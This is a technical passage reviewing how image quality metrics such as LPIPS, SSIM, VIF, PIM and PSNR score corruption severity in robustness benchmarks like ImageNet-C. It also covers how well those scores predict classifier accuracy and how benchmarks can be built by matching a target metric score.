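Bhardwaj and colleagues designed the perceptual information metric (PIM), which needs no human labels. They trained it on pairs of video frames a thirtieth of a second apart, drawn from 40,000 YouTube videos. Over such a short time, the objects in a scene stay the same, while camera noise and small movements vary. Training rewards the network for keeping information that both frames share and penalizes it for keeping information that only one contains. This assumes that people also pay little attention to details that don't last.

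PIM compares two images by splitting each into several scales of detail and using small networks to turn each scale into a probability distribution. The score is the divergence between the two images' distributions. PIM agreed with 69.1% of the human choices in Zhang and colleagues' data, almost the same rate as LPIPS with trained weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then compared PIM, LPIPS and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several resolutions, on all 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C and two more, a zoom and a sideways shift. Because the metrics have different units, they converted every score into an equivalent amount of Gaussian noise. For each corruption type and level, they computed each metric's mean score, then found which of 40 noise standard deviations, from 0.01 to 0.60, gave the closest mean score.

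Relative to noise, LPIPS was less sensitive to fog than MS-SSIM and PIM were, and MS-SSIM was more sensitive to the zoom than the other two. Bhardwaj and colleagues thought LPIPS was not sensitive enough to fog, since people could tell the foggy images from the originals at a glance, even at level 1. They suspect that the classifier's features are the cause, because a good classifier should ignore changes in lighting. The normalization step probably contributes too.

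The low fog score seems too low as a measure of visible change. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also note that the foggy images were still recognizable, so the score may be less wrong if "equally severe" means equally hard to recognize.

Training on the human choices didn't correct the imbalance and may have increased it. LPIPS matched 14 of the 17 corruption types to a lower noise level with the trained weights than without them, so training made it more sensitive to noise relative to most other effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues call their results "not necessarily conclusive". They judged the images by eye and collected no ratings, so the experiment shows that the metrics disagree but not which is right.

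Noise is also an inconsistent reference for LPIPS comparisons. *CHROMA* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, added faint noise to photographs and varied the correlation between the noise in the red, green and blue channels. LPIPS responded inconsistently to these changes. Grey and coloured noise of the same strength can therefore get different scores, so the amount of noise that matches the LPIPS score of a given fog depends on which kind of noise is used.

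LPIPS and PIM, both learned metrics, handle small shifts better than SSIM. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the original patches by two pixels and tested how well each metric still predicted which pairs people had called identical. MS-SSIM's score fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale, that of LPIPS with trained weights by about 3, and PIM's by less than 1. The test assumed that the shift wouldn't change people's answers. This is doubtful when people are asked whether two images are identical, because people in Ghildyal and Liu's experiment often noticed a two-pixel shift.

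### VIF step by step

In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik derived VIF from statistical models of photographs, distortions and the viewer. It uses no trained network.

VIF's model of photographs begins with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into subbands. Each subband holds detail of one size and orientation as a set of numbers called coefficients. VIF treats each coefficient as a random draw from a bell curve that is wide near edges and texture and narrow in smooth areas.

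The distortion model assumes that every corruption multiplies a coefficient *C* by a gain *g* and adds random noise *V*, so the degraded coefficient is *D* = *gC* + *V*. Blur lowers the gain for fine detail, a loss of contrast lowers it everywhere, and grain raises the variance of *V*. VIF estimates *g* and the variance of *V* in small windows by regressing the degraded coefficients on the original ones and treating the residuals as noise.

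The viewer is imperfect too. VIF adds a fixed amount of "visual noise" to both images to represent the limits of human sight, and then computes how many bits of information about the original scene get through. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. VIF is the information that gets through from the degraded image, divided by the information that gets through from the original. If we treat coefficients one at a time (the full version handles them in small blocks), the ratio is

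$$
\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{g_i^2 s_i^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{s_i^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}
$$

where *s_i*² is the local variance of the original coefficient, σ_v² the variance of the noise from the corruption, and σ_n² the variance of the visual noise.

For a coefficient whose variance is 15 times the visual noise, the original supplies ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Different corruptions change this as follows:

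| Change | Gain *g* | Added noise σ_v² | Bits left | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Contrast or fine detail halved | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Noise added | 1 | 3σ_n² | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Contrast raised by a fifth | 1.2 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.12 |

The second and third rows show how VIF puts different corruptions on one scale. For any coefficient, halving the gain removes as much information as adding noise with three times the variance of the visual noise, σ_n². This equivalence therefore depends on σ_n², which Sheikh and Bovik set by hand to fit human ratings. VIF was more accurate than PSNR, SSIM and a commercial metric at every value they tried, so the ratings don't seem to determine σ_n² very precisely.

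VIF also penalizes noise in smooth areas less than SSIM does. A patch of clear sky in the original image holds almost no information, so it adds little to either sum.

Halving an image's contrast lowers VIF as much as a blur that halves the detail in the subbands VIF uses. LPIPS partly cancels the loss of contrast through its normalization, while VIF reflects all of it. Fog matched to a blur by LPIPS would therefore tend to be thicker than fog matched to the same blur by VIF.

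### Where VIF's model of distortion fails

The last row of the table shows why VIF can exceed 1. Raising the contrast without adding noise makes the detail stronger relative to the visual noise, so more information gets through than from the original. Sheikh and Bovik demonstrate this with three altered copies of one photograph, all with about the same mean squared error. The copy with stretched contrast has a VIF of 1.10, the blurred copy 0.07 and the JPEG copy 0.10.

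VIF can exceed 1 when a photograph's contrast is stretched. Sheikh and Bovik, who introduced VIF, regard this as a strength, because a moderate stretch often makes a picture look better. It is awkward for a severity scale, because the stretched copy also differs visibly from the original. Researchers who later tested human recognition along a VIF scale defined "visual change" (Δv) as 1 − VIF, with negative values set to 0, so the stretched photograph gets the same Δv of 0 as an unaltered copy.

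Warps are a more serious problem because the distortion model assumes that each degraded coefficient corresponds to the original coefficient at the same position. If a warp moves fine texture by a pixel or two, the coefficients no longer line up, so the regression finds a gain near zero and treats the displaced texture as noise. VIF then indicates a large loss of information even though the texture has only moved slightly. It therefore cannot sensibly measure the severity of ImageNet-C's elastic transformation.

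Heavy JPEG compression only partly fits VIF's distortion model. Sheikh and Bovik tested the model by replacing real distortions with the combination of gain and noise that VIF had estimated, then checking whether the result looked as annoying as the original distortion. This worked well for blur, noise and moderate compression, but less well for JPEG at very low bit rates, whose block edges look like neither blur nor grain.

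The main test in the VIF paper used 779 distorted images made from 29 photographs, with about 20 to 25 people rating each image. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.949 for VIF, 0.910 for SSIM and 0.820 for PSNR. The five distortion types were blur, white noise, JPEG, JPEG2000 and transmission errors in JPEG2000 files, so the test included no weather effects or warps.

Sheikh and Bovik also plotted a separate curve of rating against score for each of the five distortion types. On a true common scale, the curves would coincide. VIF's curves lie close together where quality is good to medium but spread apart where it is poor, though less than PSNR's do. This spread is a problem for ImageNet-C because its upper levels are meant to be severe.

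Raters may lack a steady standard for very bad pictures, which could explain some of the spread. Different people rated each distortion type, in separate sessions, so a "poor" for blur may not have meant quite the same as a "poor" for noise. This limits how well these data can test equality across types.

### Rising smoothly is not enough

A severity scale should at least rise whenever a corruption gets stronger. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (Liao, Weng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested five metrics for this property because training its image restoration system required a severity score. The tests applied Gaussian blur, downsampling, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression at many strengths.

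LPIPS rose smoothly for all four, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9987 between the strength of the corruption and the mean score. The alternatives each had some irregularity:

- DISTS, which makes SSIM-like comparisons of network features, reversed direction at the strongest downsampling.
- TOPIQ-FR, another full-reference metric, and MANIQA, a no-reference metric, moved up and down under JPEG compression.
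- CLIP-IQA, also a no-reference metric, levelled off early under blur.

Liao and colleagues therefore chose LPIPS, which is reasonable for their purpose of ordering the strengths of one corruption type. But they had rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 separately for each type, which removes any difference between the types. The original LPIPS scores at the strongest settings were far apart:

| Corruption type | Strongest setting | Mean LPIPS |
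|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 40 (of 255) | 0.735 |
| Gaussian blur | width 4 pixels | 0.658 |
| Downsampling | factor 7 | 0.597 |
| JPEG compression | quality 30 | 0.130 |

After rescaling, all four settings score 1. Before rescaling, JPEG at quality 30 scores lower than noise with a standard deviation of 11, which has an LPIPS of about 0.18. That may be right, since this JPEG setting is milder than level 1 in ImageNet-C, but a smoothness test can't confirm it. If a faulty metric tripled every noise score, the rescaled noise curve would be unchanged and would still pass the test, even though the metric's scores would match each noise level to a different severity of every other corruption type.

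A metric can rise smoothly with severity and still space the levels of one corruption type incorrectly. At the midpoint of the noise range, LPIPS had covered 51% of its range, so it rose almost in a straight line. *RAID-Database* (2024) measured the human response by showing people two pairs of images and asking which pair differed more. The perceived difference grew roughly in proportion to rotation, shift and scaling, but levelled off for Gaussian noise. If the perceived difference also levels off within the noise range used for LPIPS, then LPIPS puts strong noise levels too far apart.

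### The point at which people notice a change

If a metric measures visible change on a common scale, every corruption type should have the same score at the point where it becomes visible. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) tested this for rotations, shifts, enlargements and changes in the colour of the light, using metrics that included SSIM, LPIPS and PIM, but not VIF.

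They first used TID2013, a database of rated images with 24 distortion types, to convert each metric's scores into human ratings. Five observers then tried to pick out the distorted image from pairs, in 1,500 trials altogether. The rating at which they were right 75% of the time served as the threshold of visibility, and for LPIPS it corresponds to a score of 0.017. Finally, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues calculated how large a rotation, shift or enlargement each metric needs to reach its threshold, and measured how large a change people need. For ImageNet photographs, the results were:

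| Change | People | SSIM | LPIPS | PIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (degrees) | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Shift (degrees of visual angle) | 0.23 | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Enlargement (factor) | 1.026 | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.009 |

LPIPS reaches its threshold at a rotation 24 times smaller than the smallest one people notice. PIM's threshold for shifts agrees with the human one within its wide margin of error. The results also vary with the images. On small pictures of handwritten digits, the LPIPS threshold for rotation was 3.7 degrees, close to the human threshold. None of the metrics reproduced the human thresholds for all the changes.

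The exact gaps are uncertain because human thresholds depend on the method. Older experiments, which showed artificial patterns one after the other, found a threshold about ten times lower for shifts. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues therefore also ran an easier test, which checked only whether a metric ranks the changes in the same order of sensitivity as people do. No metric passed this test either. On ImageNet photographs, people were most sensitive to enlargement and least sensitive to yellow–blue changes in the light, and for LPIPS the two extremes were swapped. Using LPIPS to match a slight rotation to other distortions could pair a change that nobody notices with one that people can see.

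## What ImageNet-C's levels score, and how machine accuracy differs at equal scores

Becker and colleagues measured the native severity levels of ImageNet-C with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, using COCO photographs. They covered 19 corruption types: the 15 standard ones and the four extras. Four of them show the main patterns:

| Corruption type | Metric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
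|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur | PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| JPEG compression | PSNR (dB) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Gaussian blur | LPIPS | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.402 | 0.462 | 0.544 |
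| Fog | LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| JPEG compression | LPIPS | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |

### Uneven steps, reversed levels and separate ranges

The steps between levels differ in size. PSNR falls by about 3 dB per level for Gaussian noise, 11.7 dB in total, but by only 2.2 dB over the whole scale for fog. Fog's PSNR falls by only 0.1 dB between levels 3 and 4, which is consistent with its settings, as only the cloud's texture changes there. For Gaussian blur, PSNR falls by 3.3 dB in the first step and 0.9 dB in the third.

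Some levels are even in the wrong order. The LPIPS of the elastic transformation rises from 0.424 at level 1 to 0.511 at level 2, then drops to 0.207 at level 3 and rises to 0.404 at level 5. PSNR shows the same reversal, rising from 12.8 dB at level 2 to 18.7 dB at level 3. Becker and colleagues explain that some lower levels shift the whole picture further than higher levels do. Shifting the picture worsens both scores more than it bothers people, so a viewer might still find the local warping at level 5 worse than the shift at level 2. There are smaller reversals in the saturation change, whose LPIPS falls from 0.187 to 0.083 between levels 2 and 3, and in frost, whose PSNR is slightly higher at level 4 than at level 3.

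The PSNR ranges of fog and JPEG do not overlap: JPEG's harshest level scores 24.4 dB and fog's mildest scores 13.9 dB, so no choice of native levels could match the two by PSNR. Yet their LPIPS scores differ by at most 0.025 at every level, even though fog's PSNR is 12.6 to 14.4 dB lower, which means it has roughly 18 to 28 times the squared error. Level 3 fog is therefore much harsher than level 3 JPEG by PSNR but about equally harsh by LPIPS.

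PSNR also ranks some corruptions in ways that conflict with their known difficulty. At level 5, brightness has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise (9.4 against 10.6 dB), yet it is one of the easiest corruptions for classifiers. Fog at level 5 has a lower PSNR than the contrast corruption (11.8 against 12.9 dB), even though the contrast corruption leaves only a fifth as much of the scene's contrast as fog does. LPIPS ranks the contrast corruption as more severe than fog (0.598 against 0.404).

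### Scores beside an object detector

The measurements come from COCO-Degradation, a benchmark for object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. It applies one degradation at a time to 5,000 COCO photographs. The degradations include the 19 types from ImageNet-C, the 24 distortions from ARNIQA, and 16 simulated camera and transmission faults.

At the same native level, the ImageNet-C types generally reduced the accuracy of the detector YOLOv10-m more than the ARNIQA distortions did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the different purposes of the two sets. They also tested three other detectors to check whether such trends hold across designs. Part of the accuracy loss from the elastic transformation is an artefact. The benchmark warps the picture but not the boxes marking the objects, so a correct detection can count as a miss.

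The camera faults include a second fog corruption, on which PSNR and LPIPS disagree. From level 3 to level 5, its PSNR rises from 10.1 to 10.7 dB, which would indicate milder corruption, but its LPIPS rises from 0.481 to 0.690, which would indicate more severe corruption. Level 2 of this fog is more severe than level 5 of the ImageNet-C fog by PSNR (10.5 against 11.8 dB) but milder by LPIPS (0.326 against 0.404).

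Becker and colleagues argue that the scores describe distortion and don't predict difficulty, because an image restoration method can improve a quality score while leaving a detector's accuracy unchanged or even lowering it. Their benchmark keeps the native levels and reports the scores with them. Their software can also select the native level closest to a target score, but with only five levels per type, it can't match corruptions whose score ranges don't overlap.

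### Two SSIM values for the same noise

In the COCO measurements, Gaussian noise at level 1 has an SSIM of 0.99. The same noise level has an SSIM of 0.58 in the measurements of Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, who scored 500 ImageNet photographs. (The first author is not the Zhang who led the work on LPIPS.) Four corruption types appear in both papers:

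| Corruption type and level | PSNR, COCO (dB) | PSNR, ImageNet (dB) | SSIM, COCO | SSIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 0.990 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 0.933 | 0.17 |
| Motion blur, 1 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.983 | 0.73 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 0.945 | 0.47 |
| Fog, 1 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 0.837 | 0.64 |
| Fog, 5 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 0.793 | 0.47 |
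| JPEG compression, 1 | 28.1 | 29.0 | 0.992 | 0.85 |
| JPEG compression, 5 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 0.979 | 0.71 |

The PSNR values agree to within 1 dB for three of the types and to within 3 dB for noise. The SSIM values differ even in their order. On COCO, noise at level 5 scores better than fog at level 1. On ImageNet, noise scores worse than fog at every level, as one would expect because SSIM penalizes noise heavily in smooth areas. Because the order of noise and fog changes, no order-preserving formula could convert one set of SSIM values into the other.

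Different photographs can't explain the gap if both papers used the standard SSIM formula. A PSNR of 22.3 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0058. The highest SSIM that such noise allows occurs in a window where half the pixels are pure black and half pure white, which gives a covariance of 0.25. The relation between SSIM and squared error then yields

$$
\frac{\mathrm{SSIM}}{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}=\frac{2\times 0.25+0.0009}{0.0058}\approx 86,\qquad \mathrm{SSIM}\approx 0.988
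$$

Ordinary photographs have far less local contrast, so an average of 0.990 is impossible with the standard constants and pixel values from 0 to 1.

Neither paper states the window size, the assumed range of pixel values or the treatment of colour. Two common mistakes in setting the range don't reproduce the number. With the range set to −1 to 1, flat patches score only about 0.38. With a range of 255 for pixel values that run from 0 to 1, the score stays above 0.998 even at level 5, where the COCO table gives 0.933.

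Becker and colleagues compared two Gaussian blurs, one from ImageNet-C and one from ARNIQA. Where both have a PSNR of about 24.3 dB, the SSIM is 0.991 for the ImageNet-C blur and 0.798 for the ARNIQA blur. The second value is closer to the 0.73 that Zhang and colleagues found for motion blur at a similar PSNR, so the ImageNet-C table is probably the unusual one. But the ARNIQA table also has odd entries, including a PSNR of 4.9 dB for the mildest level of JPEG compression and impulse noise that leaves the image unchanged at all five levels. The cause of the discrepancy is unknown, and an SSIM value from one paper is not a safe target for another.

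### Equal PSNR and SSIM, unequal accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also measured three classifiers' accuracy on each corruption, so their accuracy can be compared at equal scores. One of them, DCBM, uses the network CLIP to turn the image into a list of numbers. A middle layer converts the list into scores for 2,048 visual concepts, and a final layer uses those scores to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. DCBM's training included no corrupted images, and it classifies 70% of the clean images correctly.

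The tests used the ImageNet-C versions of motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG and fog. They also used six new types that imitate sensor faults, such as dead pixels, lost scan lines and dust, with levels tuned by PSNR and SSIM. The accuracy figures cover all 50,000 validation images. Seven combinations of type and level have an SSIM between 0.46 and 0.49:

| Corruption type and level | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy of DCBM |
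|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, 5 | 0.47 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Motion blur, 4 | 0.49 | 18.6 | 20% |
| Fog, 5 | 0.47 | 12.2 | 28% |
| Random pixel dropout, 3 | 0.49 | 17.8 | 35% |
| Row and column dropout, 4 | 0.49 | 13.9 | 44% |
| Gaussian noise, 2 | 0.46 | 21.4 | 45% |
| Structured pixel dropout, 3 | 0.49 | 18.3 | 55% |

The model is right four times as often under structured pixel dropout, which removes a regular grid of pixels, as under the strongest motion blur, even though SSIM is almost the same. Accuracy still differs when PSNR and SSIM both nearly match. Motion blur at level 5, random dropout at level 3 and structured dropout at level 3 agree to within 0.5 dB in PSNR and 0.02 in SSIM, but accuracy is 14%, 35% and 55% respectively.

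A likely reason is the way each corruption spreads its error. Structured dropout at level 3 removes one pixel in 16 and leaves the others unchanged, so a network can still detect the outlines. Motion blur smears every edge that crosses the direction of motion.

Accuracy differs by similar amounts at equal PSNR. Near 12 dB, it is 47% when a large patch covers 30% of the picture and 28% in fog. Near 24.5 dB, it is 65% with a small patch, 54% with mild Gaussian noise and 24% with JPEG at level 5. Mild fog has a PSNR 10 dB lower than this JPEG setting, but the model classifies more than twice as many foggy images correctly (56%). JPEG tends to score as mild despite its large effect on this classifier.

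Accuracy can also drop when the scores barely change. From level 3 to level 4 of fog, PSNR falls by 0.1 dB and SSIM by 0.01, while accuracy falls from 46% to 40%. The fog's texture evidently affects the model's accuracy while barely changing either metric.

Within each of the ten types, PSNR, SSIM and accuracy all fall at every step. Across types, however, lower PSNR or SSIM does not reliably mean lower accuracy. Among the ten types at level 5, the rank correlation with accuracy is about 0.48 for SSIM and −0.48 for PSNR. The negative value is weaker evidence than it looks because the six sensor faults all have a PSNR between 11.4 and 12.8 dB, so their order by PSNR is almost arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fixed severity "does not denote equal difficulty across types".

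The other two classifiers rank the seven combinations in the table in the same order, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 63% for one and from 18% to 59% for the other. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate networks would be, because all three classifiers share the same CLIP network and differ only in the layers after it.

### The gaps change with the dataset

At similar SSIM, accuracy is higher under noise than under motion blur on ImageNet, but lower on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet, at an SSIM of about 0.47, accuracy is 45% for noise and 14% for motion blur. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of DCBM built for the dataset's ten classes reaches 54% on Gaussian noise at an SSIM of 0.74 and 72% on motion blur at 0.73. A fixed correction that brought noise into line with blur on one dataset would therefore make the comparison worse on the other.

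The effect of a corruption also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy there was 16% with a patch covering 30% of the picture and 28% with level 5 fog. On ImageNet, accuracy was much higher with a patch of that size than with fog. Perhaps a patch often hides the small markings that separate one bird species from another, while most ImageNet objects have several recognizable parts. A metric that compares only the pixels of two images can't account for this because it has no information about which parts of the picture the task requires.

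### A rough test of LPIPS

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure LPIPS, but the COCO scores allow a rough comparison for the four types that both papers cover. Each cell gives the mean LPIPS on COCO, followed by DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Level | Fog | JPEG compression | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206, 56% | 0.215, 58% | 0.197, 57% | 0.329, 54% |
| 2 | 0.255, 52% | 0.258, 53% | 0.286, 48% | 0.419, 45% |
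| 3 | 0.311, 46% | 0.286, 49% | 0.364, 34% | 0.513, 30% |
| 4 | 0.340, 40% | 0.354, 37% | 0.424, 20% | 0.595, 15% |
| 5 | 0.404, 28% | 0.416, 24% | 0.458, 14% | 0.664, 5% |

For fog, JPEG and motion blur, accuracy plotted against LPIPS falls close to a single curve. Accuracy is 56–58% at an LPIPS of about 0.2, 48–49% at 0.29, and 20–28% at 0.40 to 0.42. For these three types, LPIPS tracks accuracy far better than PSNR does. JPEG and fog differ by more than 12 dB in PSNR at levels where the model is about equally accurate.

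Accuracy under Gaussian noise is above the curve. At an LPIPS of 0.419, the model classifies 45% of the noisy images correctly, about twice the share for the other corruption types at a similar score. Part of this gap is probably due to the noise on the COCO images being 2 to 3 dB stronger. If the noise levels were aligned by PSNR, accuracy at that LPIPS would be about 33%, which is still above the curve. This agrees with Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found that the trained weights make LPIPS more sensitive to noise relative to most other effects.

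The good fit for the other three types also warrants caution, because the scores and the accuracies come from different photographs. LPIPS also uses an image classifier's features, and these may respond to corruption much as CLIP does. Finally, the comparison leaves out the patches and missing pixels that caused the widest gaps for PSNR and SSIM.

### High correlations within one corruption type

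Studies that report a close link between image quality and machine recognition often look at one corruption type at a time. In an early example, Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) built *CURE-OR*, a collection of a million images of 100 everyday objects. They photographed the objects with five devices against several backgrounds and degraded the pictures in eight ways, including blur, underexposure, dirt on the lens and salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels).

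Three people set ImageNet-C's levels by eye. At level 1, the effect was visible but didn't hinder recognition. At level 5, the object was hardly recognizable, or stronger settings made no noticeable difference. Levels 2 to 4 were linearly interpolated between these two.

Temel and colleagues then sent images to two commercial recognition services, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision. For each corruption type, they formed 90 groups of images, one for every combination of device, studio backdrop and level, counting the undegraded images as a sixth level. They computed the rank correlation between a group's average accuracy and its average score on each of three full-reference metrics: PSNR, SSIM and UNIQUE (a learned metric that uses colour and structure).

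PSNR had the highest correlation for six of the eight types, from 0.64 for overexposure to 0.92 for one kind of lens dirt. SSIM was best for underexposure and UNIQUE for blur. On three databases of human quality ratings, however, PSNR was not the best of the three metrics for any group of distortions. For blur, its correlation with the ratings was 0.80, compared with 0.91 for both SSIM and UNIQUE. Temel, Lee and AlRegib suggest that SSIM and UNIQUE measure perceptual changes that don't affect a recognition algorithm.

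The comparison supports distinguishing rated quality from machine error, since the metric that tracks one best can track the other less well. It doesn't show that PSNR is a common scale, because every correlation with recognition was computed within a single corruption type, where stronger settings almost inevitably lower both PSNR and accuracy. In the DCBM results, PSNR orders the levels perfectly within each of the ten types but still fails across them.

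The services were also weak by later standards. Across all levels, on the 23 objects each service did best on, Amazon's had a correct label among its top five for 26% of the colour images and Microsoft's for 6%. Many groups must therefore have had accuracies near zero, where differences between groups carry little information.

### Quality scores without a clean original

Scoring image quality without a reference image is harder. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) tests four no-reference metrics on all 75 combinations of corruption type and level in ImageNet-C. CLIP-IQA and ARNIQA are learned metrics, BRISQUE is an older metric based on the statistics of natural images, and total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

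The researchers tested whether each metric's scores can be used to predict if a network will classify an image correctly. For each metric, they fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the photographs to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the score, then tested it on the rest. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen image the network classified correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across three networks, the AUC ranged from 0.48 for total variation to 0.60 for CLIP-IQA.

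The link with accuracy was somewhat stronger for averages over each corruption type and level. The rank correlation peaked at 0.43 for both CLIP-IQA and BRISQUE but stayed below 0.16 for ARNIQA and total variation.

Drenkow and Unberath also argue from theory that a quality score need not predict a network's answer, and they extend the argument to full-reference metrics. In their causal diagram, the image determines the score along one path and the answer along another. Once the image is fixed, neither affects the other. The score can predict the answer only if the metric and the network use some of the same features of the image.

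The argument is correct, but it applies only to a fixed image, where the score and the answer are both fixed and so can't correlate. A severity scale compares different images, and two quantities with a common cause often correlate across cases. Full-reference metrics could therefore still be useful predictors, and the experiments don't settle this because they included no such metrics.

Scores that use information about the task did better. Another classifier's confidence in its top label had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80. A version that needs no classifier trained on ImageNet takes the highest CLIP similarity between the image and the names of the 1,000 classes. Its AUC was 0.67 to 0.69, and its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.74 to 0.82.

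These scores were developed to find difficult images in a large collection, and they are useful for that. Using them as a severity scale to compare classifiers has the same drawback as matching by machine error, because a weakness that most classifiers share would look like a property of the corruption.

### Severity judged by eye

Other benchmarks don't measure severity at all. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They applied 42 effects at low, middle and high severity, choosing settings so that each step looks stronger, and seven effects that are either on or off, such as flipping the image. They didn't use full-reference or no-reference metrics to set or check the levels.

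The main results come from nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, like a view through frosted glass. At low severity, it reduced accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture. A high-severity reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, although it changes the picture's appearance far more. High-severity JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. Upsampling, which resamples the image, caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

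Saxena and colleagues conclude that the visible severity of a corruption only weakly predicts its difficulty for the models. They suspect that the models depend on the local arrangement of pixels, because their vision networks process an image in small patches. Glass blur and resampling disturb this arrangement, while changing the brightness leaves it intact.

Within most types, accuracy still tends to fall further at higher severity. Each severity level had 378 pairings of a model with an effect. Accuracy on MMBench fell by no more than one point in 80% of these pairings at low severity and in 25% at high severity. It fell by more than 10 points in 2 pairings at low severity and in 38 at high severity. The link between severity and accuracy is weak mainly when different types are compared, as in the DCBM results.

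Glass blur is an exception, because its effect shrank as its severity rose. The average drop for the Qwen3-VL models went from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 and then 4.1, and the InternVL3.5 models showed the same pattern. Strong glass blur may be easier for the models, but the levels could also be out of order. In the COCO measurements of ImageNet-C's own glass blur, level 2 has a slightly higher PSNR than level 1, and level 4 a higher one than level 3, while LPIPS rises at every step. Saxena and colleagues chose their own settings, so these scores don't directly apply to their levels. They have the clean originals, so a full-reference metric would show whether their strong version differs more from the original than their mild one.

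## Building benchmarks by matching a metric score

The COCO measurements describe severity levels that benchmark builders had already set by hand. In metric matching, the builder instead chooses a score first and then searches for the setting of each corruption type that produces it.

### The procedure

Let *T_c*(*x*, *θ*) be the image *x* after corruption type *c* with setting *θ*, such as a noise standard deviation or a JPEG quality. For *N* clean images and a metric *d*, the mean score is

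$$
m_c(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d\big(x_n,\,T_c(x_n,\theta)\big)
$$

Matching means finding, for each corruption type, a *θ* at which this mean equals a common target. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a metric and a target score. PSNR makes the pixel change equal, while SSIM and LPIPS aim at equal visible change.
2. Measure the mean score at many settings, using the same images each time.
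3. Check that the score keeps moving in one direction as the corruption gets stronger.
4. Solve for the setting that gives the target score.
5. Look at the resulting images.

The second step needs closely spaced settings because scores rarely rise in a straight line. Liao and colleagues measured LPIPS for Gaussian blur at 41 widths, from 0 to 4 pixels. The score reached half its maximum at a width of 1.3 pixels and three quarters at 2.2. A builder who measured only the two ends and interpolated linearly would choose a width of 2 pixels for the halfway score, but the score there is 72% of the maximum. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), which tests metrics for software that renders a scene from new viewpoints, uses 20 levels for each of its 12 corruption types.

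If the score reverses direction, several settings can have the same score, so matching it does not identify a single setting. A smooth average can also hide reversals in individual images. Similarly, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, reports that average model error rises at every step for all 23 corruption types, but warns that this need not hold for every image or model.

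For the fourth step, Liao and colleagues interpolate linearly between neighbouring settings, and Bhardwaj and colleagues take the nearest of their 40 noise levels. Bisection is more exact. The builder tries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the range about a thousandfold. JPEG quality is normally a whole number, so the compressed image's score can only come close to the target. Fog and snow in ImageNet-C each have more than one parameter, so many combinations can reach the same score, and the builder must decide which parameters to hold fixed.

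Inspecting the images is necessary because a matched score can conceal a programming error or a corruption that has wiped out the picture.

### One setting for all images, or one for each

A benchmark builder can match the average score of a dataset or the score of each image. The difference matters when brightening, for example, two photographs with the same contrast. In the dark photograph, half the pixels have the value 0.05 and half 0.15. In the bright one, the values are 0.65 and 0.75. Brightening adds a constant to every pixel and caps the result at 1. The table gives the constant needed for each photograph to reach an SSIM of 0.7, treating each photograph as a single SSIM window.

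| Matching | Photograph | Amount added | SSIM | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both | Dark | 0.280 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Average of both | Bright | 0.280 | 0.90 | 70% |
| Each image | Dark | 0.145 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Each image | Bright | 0.312 | 0.70 | 38% |

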